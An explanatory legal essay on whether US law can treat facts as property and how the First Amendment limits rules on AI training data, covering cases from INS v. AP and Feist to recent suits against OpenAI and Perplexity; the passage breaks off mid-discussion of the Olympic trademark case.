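# Free information, information as property, and the First Amendment limits on US rules for AI data

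## What do "free information" and "information as property" mean in American law?

In the United States, nobody owns information merely because they found it, paid for it or appear in it. A person who reads a fact in a newspaper, a court file or a web page may usually repeat it, sell it or build a product on it, unless a particular law gives someone else the right to object. Copyright, patent and trademark law create many such rights, but they do not cover most of what people call information, such as news events, prices, addresses, measurements and the details companies hold about their customers. Courts and legislatures have at times protected that material too. These protections limit what other people may say or pass on, so they raise questions under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press.

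The dispute now reaches artificial intelligence, because developers build AI models from training data (the text, images and other records from which a model learns) and legislators have begun to regulate those data. A developer that holds five collections can serve as a running example:

- facts from news reports;
- home addresses from public records, such as property registers;
- pharmacy sales records, which show what each doctor prescribed;
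- posts and face photographs from public web pages, which the developer got by scraping, that is, by copying pages automatically and in bulk;
- genome sequences of viruses, from scientific databases.

Different people would object to each. A publisher would object because it paid the reporters who found the news. Residents may not want strangers at the door, doctors may not want drug companies studying their habits, and the people in the photographs never agreed to have their faces used to train a model. Officials would object to the use of the genomes because they fear that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Copyright, patent and trademark law offer little help to any of these objectors except the photographers and the people who wrote the posts.

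### What the intellectual property statutes leave out

Those three bodies of federal law, together called the intellectual property statutes, protect different things, according to the government guide *Protecting Intellectual Property in the United States*. Copyright covers original works of authorship, published or not, and authors have it without registering. A patent covers a new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter, and an inventor must apply to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office to get one. A trademark covers words, names, symbols, sounds or colors that identify the source of goods.

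Copyright protects the way an author expresses a fact, but not the fact itself, nor an idea, system or method of operation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Does Copyright Protect?*. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for jurors in the western states, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of what nobody can copyright. The Supreme Court had settled this for white-pages listings in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991, reprinted by FindLaw). Copyright therefore leaves the developer free to use the home addresses, and the fact in a news report that a bank has failed. But the developer may have to copy the whole article to extract that fact, and the copy can raise a copyright question of its own.

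The same distinction applies to photographs. In the Copyright Office's example of a sighting of Elvis, copyright covers a photograph that someone took of him, but not the sighting or the subject of the photograph. If a woman's face appears in the developer's collection, whoever took the photograph normally owns the copyright in it, and she has no copyright in her face.

Patent law excludes products of nature. The Fed Circuit Blog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* reports the Supreme Court's 2013 holding that a naturally occurring segment of DNA is a product of nature and that isolating it does not make it patentable. The Court also held that laboratory-made complementary DNA can be patented because it does not occur naturally. The case concerned human DNA, but the same reasoning applies to the genome of a wild virus.

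Trademark law allows others to mention a brand truthfully. In *Prestonettes v. Coty* (1924), a firm that repackaged Coty's powder and perfume wanted to name Coty on its labels. The Supreme Court said that a trademark lets its owner stop others from selling their goods as the owner's, but does not stop them from using the word "to tell the truth". So a drug maker cannot use its trademark to keep a medicine's name out of pharmacy records.

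Most personal information falls outside the copyright, patent and trademark statutes. Someone's address, illness or daily route to work is not a work of authorship, an invention or a brand.

### The two positions

The free-information default is the position that anyone may use and repeat facts and ideas once they are public, unless a specific law validly provides otherwise. Its best-known statement is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), a U.S. Supreme Court case between two news agencies. He wrote that knowledge and ideas, once voluntarily communicated to others, become "free as the air to common use".

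Brandeis argued that news does not become property just because it costs money to gather and people will pay for it. Property requires a legal right to exclude other people, and the law had granted that right over products of the mind only in limited categories, for reasons of public policy. Trade secret cases look like exceptions, but he explained that the wrong in them lies in how the person got the secret. Courts will stop someone who gets it by fraud or by breaking a promise, but anyone who works it out fairly may use it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing separately in the same case, also said that property is "a creation of law" and does not arise from value.

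Information as property is the position that someone may hold a right to exclude others from using or passing on information, as an owner excludes others from land. Those who gather information base their claim to it on their labor. The Associated Press told the Court that its news was property because it cost money to produce and others would pay for it. The majority partly agreed, saying that a rival who copies the news and sells it is trying "to reap where it has not sown", and that if every rival could do so, the return would no longer cover the cost of gathering the news. But it recognized a right only against a competitor, and assumed that the agency had none against the public once the news was published.

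People whom the information describes argue from privacy, and here Brandeis is on the other side. In 1890 he and Samuel Warren published "The Right to Privacy". *Data Privacy Speech and the Right to Be Forgotten After Sorrell* (Richards, 2013) traces the disclosure tort to that article. The tort lets people sue over the hurt feelings caused when someone makes their personal information public. Other writers have based the claim on ownership instead of injury, which would give people something like an intellectual property right in facts about themselves. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, disagreed in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*. He argued that the intellectual property rights courts already accept as limits on speech generally do not let anyone stop the communication of facts. He also doubted that the ownership rationale would stay limited to privacy, since people were already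 using it to argue for a law protecting databases and for a wider right of publicity (control over the commercial use of one's name or likeness).

The best reply to Volokh draws on Brandeis's own wording. Brandeis spoke of knowledge that someone had communicated voluntarily, and much personal information does not fit that description. The law requires the filing that puts a resident's name in a property register, and a phone records its owner's movements whether or not the owner thinks about it. The Washington Examiner's *Information as property* (2023), an opinion column, treats phone location records as a direct test of property rights in information. It cites *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which government agents had used such records to trace a robbery suspect without a warrant. A property right in that case would protect a person against the police, but enforcing the same right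 against a newspaper or an AI developer would put the government on the owner's side and raise the First Amendment objection.

Pamela Samuelson (1989), in *Information as Property*, asked whether two Supreme Court decisions of the 1980s signaled a change in the law's traditional reluctance to treat information as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) concerned a pesticide statute that let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's test data to judge a later applicant's product, and publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets in such data could be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. In the other decision, a 1987 case also called *Carpenter v. United States*, a newspaper columnist had leaked the contents of coming columns to stock traders. The Court held unanimously that an employee who leaks an employer's confidential business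 information embezzles property. Coffee (1988), in *Hush!*, objected that the embezzlement analogy is inconsistent with most trade secret statutes.

Neither ruling gave anyone a right over facts already in public. Both involved secrets, and Brandeis's scheme could already handle such cases as breaches of confidence. The rulings changed the label to "property", and a court that starts from that label may see less need to ask how the defendant got the information. Samuelson (1991) found computing professionals divided over the same issue after prosecutors charged Craig Neidorf, an electronic publisher.

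Diane Zimmerman (1992) argued in *Information as Speech, Information as Goods* that the two positions had rarely met because judges and scholars had, for three centuries, considered the value of speech and the value of property separately. As a result, property rights could expand to cover speech, for instance in privacy and right-of-publicity cases, with hardly anyone weighing the two values against each other. The 1918 news case partly supports her argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* connects the opinions of Holmes and Brandeis with the free speech cases both men were deciding in the same period. Yet neither opinion rested on the First Amendment, even though the suit was about who may repeat the news.

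### When the First Amendment applies

The First Amendment restrains government. Its text mentions only Congress, but courts have read the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) to extend it to states and localities, as the Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* explains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A social network therefore does not violate the First Amendment by blocking a scraper, and neither does an AI company whose model will not repeat a home address.

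Lawyers call the line between government and private conduct the state-action doctrine. The Constitution can still limit private property claims, because someone who claims to own a fact has to sue to silence anybody, and a judge then orders the defendant to stop or to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991). Dan Cohen, who was working on a Republican campaign for governor of Minnesota, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to name him. Two newspapers named him anyway. His employer fired him the same day, and he sued over the broken promise. The Court found state action because state law created the duty and Minnesota's courts would use their official power to enforce it.

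Cohen still won on the next point, by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the law enforcing promises applies to everyone, not only the press, so its effect on truthful reporting was incidental, and that the newspapers had accepted the limit themselves. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that the suit penalized truthful reporting about a political campaign. The ruling helps a website whose terms of use forbid scraping more than a publisher who claims the facts in its news reports, because the website can argue that the developer made a promise, while the publisher has to rely on a rule about the information itself.

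### How strictly courts review a law

When the First Amendment applies, much depends on which test a court uses. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on publishing judges' home addresses is content-based, but a ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is not. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is the least speech-restrictive way to serve a compelling interest (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

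Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally, is easier to satisfy. The government must still prove that the law serves an important interest and is not substantially broader than that interest requires. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this standard and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court noted in the same case that a law restricting only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, gets rational-basis review. Under that standard, the challenger carries the burden and usually loses.

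Because the tests differ so much, the parties fight hardest over which one applies. *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, concerned a Colorado ban on conversion therapy for minors, which a counselor challenged because her therapy consisted only of talk. Two lower courts had upheld the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech incidentally, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. The Supreme Court reversed, concluding that the law regulated her speech by viewpoint and that the government therefore had to prove the law was narrowly tailored to compelling interests, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Developers and regulators can expect the same fight over whether a data rule governs speech or conduct.

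Courts apply separate tests to business speech. Commercial speech, which proposes a sale or is closely tied to one, usually gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a utility's advertising. If the speech is truthful and the product lawful, the government must prove that it has a substantial interest and that the restriction directly advances that interest and reaches no further than necessary. Courts ordinarily review compelled speech, which the government requires a person or company to make, as strictly as a ban on speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, they are more lenient when a law requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its own goods or services. The government then has to show little more than that the statement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and does not unduly burden the business.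 Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies beyond advertising.

### Five things a data law can regulate

People speak loosely of "regulating data", but a statute can take hold at several points between the source of a fact and its audience.

| Act | What the rule governs | An example from the five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether someone may reach the information at all | Keeping outsiders out of a pharmacy's computers |
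| Collection | Gathering and storing what one can reach | Requiring consent before anyone harvests face photographs |
| Use | What a holder does with the information, short of passing it on | Forbidding a developer to train a model on virus genomes |
| Disclosure | Passing the information to others | Forbidding publication of home addresses |
| Forced disclosure | What the holder must reveal | Making a developer list the news sites behind its data |

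Courts give disclosure the strongest protection. As *Cohen* restated the rule, a state that wants to punish a newspaper for publishing true, lawfully obtained information of public significance needs an interest of the highest order. Access gets much less protection, and *Cohen* also noted that reporters may not break into an office to gather news. Because the publisher's protection depends on having obtained the information lawfully, a valid limit on access can decide a later case about publication. Whether the government can force disclosure depends on who is asking and why. A reporter must answer a grand jury's questions even about a confidential source, while a law that makes a company publish a statement to its customers raises a compelled speech problem.

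The law is least settled on collection and use. Copying a web page looks like conduct rather than speech, but people can't report information they aren't allowed to gather. The leading case on use is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling pharmacy records and using them to market drugs. Training an AI model is a more unusual kind of use because it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, without anyone needing to read the records. But a trained model can sometimes reproduce a record from its training data when a user asks. If that record includes a home address, the developer's use of the address has become a disclosure.

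## Can the law give someone exclusive rights in facts that copyright and patent leave free?

A publisher that cannot copyright its facts may still ask for a narrower right than ownership, the right to stop a rival from selling those facts while they are fresh. The Supreme Court recognized such a right in 1918 in *International News Service v. Associated Press*, over Brandeis's dissent. The right survives in New York, but federal law has left it so narrow that publishers rarely win with it. Companies have done better with trade secret law, although it protects information only while it remains secret. Congress has considered broader rights several times but has not enacted them.

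### The news agencies in 1918

The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of about 950 daily newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news, roughly $3.5 million a year. Its rival, International News Service (INS), spent about $2 million and served about 400 papers. AP sued INS, alleging that it had bribed employees of AP newspapers for early copy, persuaded AP members to break the cooperative's rules, and copied news from the bulletin boards and early editions of AP papers. The trial judge forbade the first two practices at once. Only the copying reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and it was the harder question because the news was already public when INS copied it.

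Copying was profitable because most foreign news arrived in New York, and eastern papers printed it hours before western papers went to press. INS could telegraph an AP story west from an early edition, and its customers there would publish at least as early as AP's members, for the price of the telegram. INS had some excuse, which Brandeis mentioned in his dissent: foreign governments had reportedly barred it from using their cables during the war.

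Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the majority, called the news "quasi property", his term for a right that held only against competitors. A reader could pass on a paper's contents for free. Even INS could treat an AP story as a tip, send its own reporter to check it and sell the result. AP did the same with INS stories, and the appeals court had called the practice "incurably journalistic". But until the news had lost its commercial value, INS could not sell AP's story, even reworded, without doing its own reporting. Pitney admitted that this time limit was vague and suggested that a fixed period might be better, but he left the order as it stood.

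Holmes saw a smaller wrong in INS's selling AP's news without naming AP, which falsely implied that INS's own people had gathered it. Western readers might even conclude that AP had copied from INS. Because INS could correct the falsehood by crediting AP, Holmes would have made it wait some hours before publishing AP's news only if it did not give express credit.

Brandeis would have allowed the copying. He cited an English case in which a press agency had bought the exclusive right to photograph a dog show, and the court refused to stop another publisher from printing its own pictures. If the people who stage an event have no exclusive right to news of it, he argued, an agency that reports events has none either. He also thought a court was the wrong body to create such a right. A legislature could investigate the business and set conditions, such as protecting news only if the agency supplied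 every paper at a reasonable price. INS's lawyers had pointed out that Congress had failed to pass a bill protecting news for 24 hours.

The majority's rule lost its legal basis in 1938, when the Supreme Court held in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* that federal courts may not make general common law. A news agency that wants the same protection today has to rely on state law.

### Why a telephone directory's listings are free

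*Feist* (1991) concerned telephone listings. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas phone company, published a directory because the state required it to. Feist Publications wanted to sell a single directory covering eleven phone companies' areas, and only Rural refused to license its listings. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious people Rural had invented to catch copyists.

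Rural won in the lower courts, which followed the "sweat of the brow" doctrine that a compiler earned copyright by the work of collecting. The Supreme Court rejected that doctrine. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned from the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress give "Authors" exclusive rights in their "Writings". An author originates something, and the person who first discovers a fact has not originated it. A compiler may hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but an alphabetical list of everyone with a phone shows no originality.

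O'Connor rested the decision on the Constitution as well as the Copyright Act, so Congress cannot use its copyright power to protect facts for the labor of finding them. Had she relied on the Act alone, Congress could have changed the result by amending it. She noted that compilers might still have a claim for unfair competition in some circumstances. That claim arises under state law, so it fails if federal law preempts it. Federal law preempts state law that conflicts with it or enters a field reserved to it.

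### How federal law displaces state rights

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in two 1964 cases. In one of them, *Sears, Roebuck v. Stiffel*, a lamp maker held patents on a pole lamp, and Sears sold a nearly identical one for less. The lower courts held the patents invalid but still ordered Sears to stop, under Illinois unfair competition law. The Supreme Court reversed, because otherwise Illinois could grant a monopoly with no end date on a lamp that did not deserve a patent, while even a valid patent expires.

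The Court applied the rule to a fluorescent light fixture in *Compco v. Day-Brite Lighting*, decided the same day. Justice Hugo Black wrote that federal policy allows people to copy "whatever the federal patent and copyright laws leave in the public domain". A state could still require labels so that buyers know who made the fixture, which is close to the remedy Holmes had proposed for the news.

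Taken literally, Black's words would end every state right in published facts. The Court narrowed the rule slightly in *Goldstein v. California* (1973), when it let California punish people who copied music tapes, because Congress had not yet given those recordings federal copyright and had left them to the states. But in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989) it unanimously returned to the principle of *Sears*. Bonito had sold a fiberglass hull for years without applying for a patent. Florida then made it illegal to use someone else's hull as the form for a mold. The state argued that competitors could still copy the hull in other ways, but the Court held that Florida could not give patent-like protection to a design already on public sale.

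Those cases concern designs. For written material, Congress set a rule in section 301 of the Copyright Act, in force since 1978. As the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2025) explained in *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, section 301 bars a state-law claim if both the work is of a type that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as reproduction or distribution.

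Suppose a newspaper sues a rival under state law for repeating its report that a bank had failed. A news article is a type of work that copyright covers, and the newspaper can't avoid this by suing only over the bare fact, which copyright does not cover. In 1997 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the uncopyrightable parts of a work count together with the rest, since otherwise states could grant rights in material that Congress meant to leave free. Because the newspaper is complaining about copying, its claim is also equivalent to a copyright claim. The state-law claim therefore fails, even though federal copyright law does not protect the fact either.

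Publishers can fairly object that Congress never decided that facts should always be free. It only declined to cover them by copyright, and under *Goldstein*, states may be able to act where Congress has not. The history of section 301 gives publishers limited support, since the House committee that reported the bill wrote that states should still be able to stop a competitor who systematically takes "hot" news. Courts apply an "extra element" test, under which a state claim survives preemption if it requires proof of something beyond copying, such as a breach of confidence. Judges still disagree about whether a breach of a website's terms of use is enough, as *X Corp. v. Bright Data* illustrates.

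### What remains of the hot news claim

A hot news claim is a claim that a competitor has taken time-sensitive facts gathered at the claimant's expense. The Second Circuit defined its modern form in *National Basketball Association v. Motorola* (1997), over a pager that displayed the scores of games in progress. The claimant must prove that:

- it gathered or generated the information at a cost;
- the information is time-sensitive;
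- the defendant is free-riding on its efforts;
- the two compete directly in a product or service;
- such free-riding would so weaken the incentive to produce the product or service that its existence or quality would be substantially threatened.

The court treated the time-sensitive value of the facts, the free-riding and the threat to the product's existence as the extra elements that let a claim survive preemption under section 301. The basketball league lost because it could not show free-riding. Motorola's partner employed people to follow the games on television or radio and type in the scores, so the pager service had paid to collect the facts itself, even though the league had staged the games.

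*Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011) made the claim even harder to win. Barclays and other large investment banks researched companies' shares and sent their recommendations to clients before the market opened. Theflyonthewall.com, a financial news website, obtained the recommendations and published them as headlines. The trial judge ordered it to delay publishing each one so that the banks' clients could trade first. The Second Circuit reversed, reasoning that the recommendations were themselves news, which the website collected, collated and attributed to the banks that made them. The court contrasted this with INS, which had sold AP's reporting as its own.

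Crediting the source therefore matters far more than it did in 1918. Pitney wrote that INS's failure to name its source made the wrong worse but was not its essence, so a competitor that took AP's stories and credited AP would still have lost. After *Barclays* that competitor would probably win, which is much closer to what Holmes proposed. For a publisher, credit is a poor substitute for protection, because a reader who already has the facts has less reason to buy the paper that first reported them.

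### Secrets as property

Supporters of information as property can also point to three Supreme Court decisions about secrets, which the Court protected more firmly.

In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), a chemical company had been the first to grow a 17-inch crystal useful for detecting radiation. Former employees who had promised confidentiality joined a competitor, which soon grew one too. The competitor argued that patent law displaced Ohio's trade secret law, as it had displaced Illinois's protection of the lamp. The Court disagreed because trade secret law protects much less than a patent does. As Brandeis had noted, it lets a rival work out the secret by fair means, such as studying a product it has bought. The Court therefore expected that inventors with a good claim to a patent would seldom choose secrecy, and that trade secret law would do little harm to federal patent policy.

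*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide data case, had a similar limit. The government may have to pay for trade secrets that it takes, but the Court also held that a company which discloses its secret to people under no duty of confidentiality loses the property. Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality, and its remedy was money, not an order keeping the data secret. (xAI has made a takings claim of this kind against California's disclosure law for training data.)

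*Carpenter v. United States* (1987) involved a columnist for *The Wall Street Journal*, whose rules made a column's contents confidential until publication. The Court held that the newspaper had a property right in the exclusive use of the column before publication, and quoted Pitney's description of news as a business's stock in trade. After publication, anyone could trade on the column's contents.

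These cases matter for the developer's first collection only if someone at a newspaper leaks unpublished stories to the developer. The publisher may then have a strong claim. Trade secret law gives the publisher no claim against a developer that learns the same facts from the published paper.

### The database bills

*Feist* worried companies that compiled directories, price lists and legal or scientific data, because a rival could now copy at little cost what had taken them years to collect. In 1996 the European Union's database directive gave them another reason to seek legislation. It created a 15-year right to stop others from extracting substantial parts of a database made with substantial investment, but foreign companies got this right only if their own countries offered comparable protection.

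A bill introduced in Congress that year would have protected databases for 25 years, but it did not become law. In 1998 the House passed a different measure, the Collections of Information Antipiracy Act, and added it to the bill that became the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Negotiators for the two chambers dropped it before final passage. They kept a section protecting boat hull designs, which gave hull makers much of the protection that Florida could not grant them under *Bonito Boats*. In 1999 the House Judiciary and Commerce committees backed competing database bills, and neither became law.

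Congress's last serious attempt to protect databases, in 2003 and 2004, borrowed from the hot news cases. The bill covered databases that had cost substantial money to produce, and liability required both time-sensitive copying and a threat to the product's existence or quality. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, the Commerce Committee preferred a weaker alternative, and neither version reached a House floor vote.

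Librarians, scientists and internet companies led the opposition. Scientists feared that they would need permission to combine data from many sources. Opponents also worried about facts with only one possible source, such as a stock exchange's prices or a league's own statistics. A rival cannot gather such facts independently, so a right in the database amounts to a right in the facts. Opponents doubted that the problem existed, because the American database industry had kept growing after *Feist*. Evidence from Europe later supported them. When the European Commission evaluated its directive in 2005, it called the new right's effect on database production unproven and found about as many European databases in a leading industry directory in 2004 as in 1998.

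Supporters argued that Congress could pass the law under its power over interstate commerce, which it had used to protect trademarks after the Supreme Court struck down a trademark law based on the copyright clause in 1879. Opponents answered that Congress may not use one power to escape a limit built into another. The Court had applied that rule to bankruptcy laws in 1982, and in *Feist* it had held that the copyright clause requires originality. In July 1998 lawyers at the Justice Department warned the White House that the House bill raised difficult questions about Congress's power and about the First Amendment, since the bill would punish people for distributing facts. Congress never passed the law, so no court has had to decide these questions. The commerce argument seems plausible for a short right against direct competitors, which resembles ordinary unfair competition law, but much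 weaker for a 25-year right, which would be hard to distinguish from a copyright in facts.

### News facts and AI companies

The developer's first collection holds facts from news reports, and *The New York Times* and the publishers of the *Daily News* have already brought misappropriation claims over similar material. They argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained models on their articles without permission, and that the models produced the same kind of informative text and cost the papers subscriptions and advertising. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claims in April 2025. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the papers cannot simply file the claims again.

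Stein found no free-riding, mainly because of the papers' own examples. Many of the prompts asked for an article by its title, and some also named the newspaper, so the source was clear. Other prompts quoted a passage and got more of the same article, so the user already had part of it. The papers also did not allege that ChatGPT reproduced the articles in those outputs while they were still fresh.

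The *Times* made a separate claim for Wirecutter, its product review service. Stein said that reviews journalists develop over years of testing are not breaking news, and that the chatbots had named Wirecutter as the source. He accepted that the companies might well be misappropriating the recommendations and profiting from them, but ruled that section 301 displaced any state-law claim over this.

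The way the papers built their case may partly explain the result. They were also suing for copyright infringement, for which they wanted long verbatim passages, and one way to get those from a chatbot is to name or quote the article. A good hot news case needs different evidence. Someone would ask what happened this morning, and the chatbot would answer from an exclusive that one paper had published minutes earlier, without naming the paper. Training alone is unlikely to produce that, because a model usually learns from articles long after they are published. A system that looks up current web pages and writes its answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) could do it easily.

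CNN (2026) described a product of this type when it sued the search company Perplexity in May. CNN quoted Perplexity's offer of "real-time access" to results from a continuously refreshed index and accused the company of "free riding on CNN reporting". But it treated this as copyright and trademark infringement. A hot news claim would have met the obstacle from *Barclays*, since a search product that names its sources gives credit. CNN's best reply is that credit no longer brings readers. It cites a study by TollBit, which found that AI bots send 95.7% less referral traffic than traditional Google search. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it has an interest in that number, but even a much smaller drop would hurt CNN. Pitney might have found the argument persuasive. Under the present test, the argument bears on whether free-riding threatens CNN's existence, but does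 little to show that Perplexity is passing off CNN's work as its own.

Copyright law has preempted other state claims too. In December 2025, Stein held that it preempted the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim over OpenAI's training, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Sookman (2025) points to two California decisions from 2024 that dismissed similar claims about AI training. The exceptions so far depend on contractual promises. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* reports that in March 2026 a California federal judge found Reddit's state claims against Anthropic different in kind from copyright claims because they alleged breaches of Reddit's user agreement.

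That leaves publishers arguing over how closely an AI summary may follow their prose. Stein ruled in April 2025 that bullet-point summaries of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting did not infringe, because they gave the facts in a different arrangement and wording. In November 2025, another judge of the same court considered a suit by publishers against the AI company Cohere, partly over "substitutive summaries" of their articles. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the judge acknowledged that the underlying facts were free but refused to dismiss the claim at that early stage. The developer faces little risk from state law in keeping its list of news facts. Its larger risk is a copyright claim, either over the articles it copied to make the list or over a model that answers questions in wording too close to the reporters' own.

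## Why is copyright allowed to restrict speech, and does the reason extend to new rights in information?

People who want a new legal right in news, databases or personal data have a quick answer to the First Amendment objection. A court can order someone to stop printing another writer's poem, and hardly anyone calls the order censorship. If copyright may restrict speech in this way, they ask, why not a right in facts? Their argument from property has four steps:

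1. Copyright restricts speech, and courts uphold it.
2. Courts uphold it because it is property.
3. Legislatures may create new kinds of property.
4. Therefore legislatures may create property rights in information too.

Both sides agree that enforcing a copyright can restrict speech. A theater company that stages a play is speaking, and when a judge orders it to stop because it has no license, the government has restricted its speech. The two sides disagree about the reason courts give for allowing this, and about whether a legislature can get the same treatment for a new right by calling it property.

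### The Supreme Court's reasons

In 1979 someone secretly gave *The Nation*, a political magazine, the unpublished memoirs of former President Gerald Ford. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 to print a 7,500-word excerpt about his pardon of Richard Nixon. *The Nation* published first, with a 2,250-word article that included 300 to 400 words copied from the manuscript, and *Time* canceled its excerpt and refused to pay the remaining $12,500. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the magazine argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the importance of a president's own account excused the copying.

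Six justices disagreed. Justice O'Connor, who later wrote *Feist*, found that copyright law already protects free speech in two ways. Nobody can copyright a fact or an idea, so *The Nation* could have reported in its own words everything Ford disclosed about the pardon. The fair use defense also lets people copy some of the expression for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Given these protections, O'Connor saw no need for a special exception for public figures' writings. Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that such a narrow view of fair use would give copyright owners control over information as well as words.

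The Supreme Court made the two limits central in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Congress had added 20 years to every copyright, including those already in force. As a result, no work then under copyright would become free for two decades, according to *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024). Eric Eldred, who published old books on the internet, challenged the extension of existing copyrights and lost by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion gave several reasons. The Framers adopted the copyright clause and the First Amendment close together, so they evidently thought the two compatible. Copyright encourages people to write and publish by giving them something to sell. It "gives the holder no monopoly on any knowledge", since a reader may use every fact and idea in a book, and fair use covers some copying of the words.

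Ginsburg added that the First Amendment "bears less heavily when speakers assert the right to make other people's speeches". She contrasted copyright with laws that burden the communication of particular facts or ideas. That contrast makes it harder to justify extending copyright's treatment to a right in facts, because such a right burdens the communication of particular facts.

The appeals court in Eldred's case had called copyrights "categorically immune from challenges under the First Amendment". That would be right if copyright were immune because it is property, but the Supreme Court thought the statement too broad. It held only that further First Amendment review is unnecessary when Congress "has not altered the traditional contours of copyright protection". In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer (2003) proposed somewhat more careful review whenever someone plausibly claims that a copyright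 statute seriously and unjustifiably restricts the spread of speech.

Nine years later, in *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what the traditional contours were. The case concerned a law that restored copyright in foreign works, including music by Prokofiev and Shostakovich, that Americans had been free to perform and copy. Conductors and publishers argued that Congress had always left public domain works alone. The federal appeals court in Denver agreed that restoring copyright in these works required further First Amendment review, but then upheld the law. Ginsburg, again writing for the majority, held that no further review was needed because the traditional contours were the distinction between ideas and expression and the fair use defense, and the law had changed neither. She also pointed out that the first Congress, in 1790, had granted copyright in works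 that people could previously copy.

*Golan* weakened the public domain as a constitutional principle by allowing Congress to restore copyright in foreign works, such as symphonies, that had been free to use. But the law it upheld restored rights only in expression, so the facts and ideas in those works remained free.

The historical reason in *Eldred* is less secure. In *Copyright and Freedom of Expression in Historical Perspective*, Samuelson (2003) described the idea that copyright and free expression support each other as the modern view. In England before 1710, the printers' guild that controlled the right to copy books also helped suppress books the Crown disliked. The Framers may have thought their own limited copyright harmless, but this history gives little reason to assume that exclusive rights in general are.

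When the Court explains why copyright is compatible with the First Amendment, it relies mainly on what copyright leaves people free to use. *Harper & Row* gives the argument from property some support, since O'Connor called copyright a "marketable right" there, which is a fair description of property. But the Court mentions the market to explain why Congress grants copyrights, not why the First Amendment allows them.

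### Creating property does not settle the question

Legislatures can create property. The first federal copyright law covered only maps, charts and books, and Congress later added photographs, films and sound recordings. Holmes and Brandeis both based their opinions in the Associated Press case on the idea that property comes from law. But that idea weakens the argument that calling information property justifies restricting speech, because the First Amendment restrains the legislature that creates the property. If the label were enough, a city could give its mayor the exclusive right to describe how he does his job, and then sue newspapers that described it.

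The Supreme Court considered an argument of this kind in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), after Texas prosecuted a man for burning an American flag at a political protest. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that if Congress could give the US Olympic Committee a limited property right in the word "Olympic", Congress or a state could recognize a similar interest in the flag. Five justices still held that the prosecution violated the First Amendment.

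Rehnquist took the Olympic example from a case the Court had decided two years earlier, and that case remains the best precedent for the argument from property.

### Three rulings that favor new rights

In 1978 Congress gave the United States Olympic Committee control over commercial and promotional uses of the word "Olympic". Unlike an ordinary trademark owner, the committee did not have to prove that a use was likely to confuse anyone. San Francisco Arts & Athletics, a nonprofit group, planned a "Gay Olympic Games" for 1982 and sold T-shirts and bumper stickers to pay for it. In *San Francisco Arts & Athletics v. United States Olympic Committee* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected the group's free speech defense. Relying on the majority opinion in the Associated Press case, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that an organization whose labor and money give a word value may obtain "a limited property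 right in the word".

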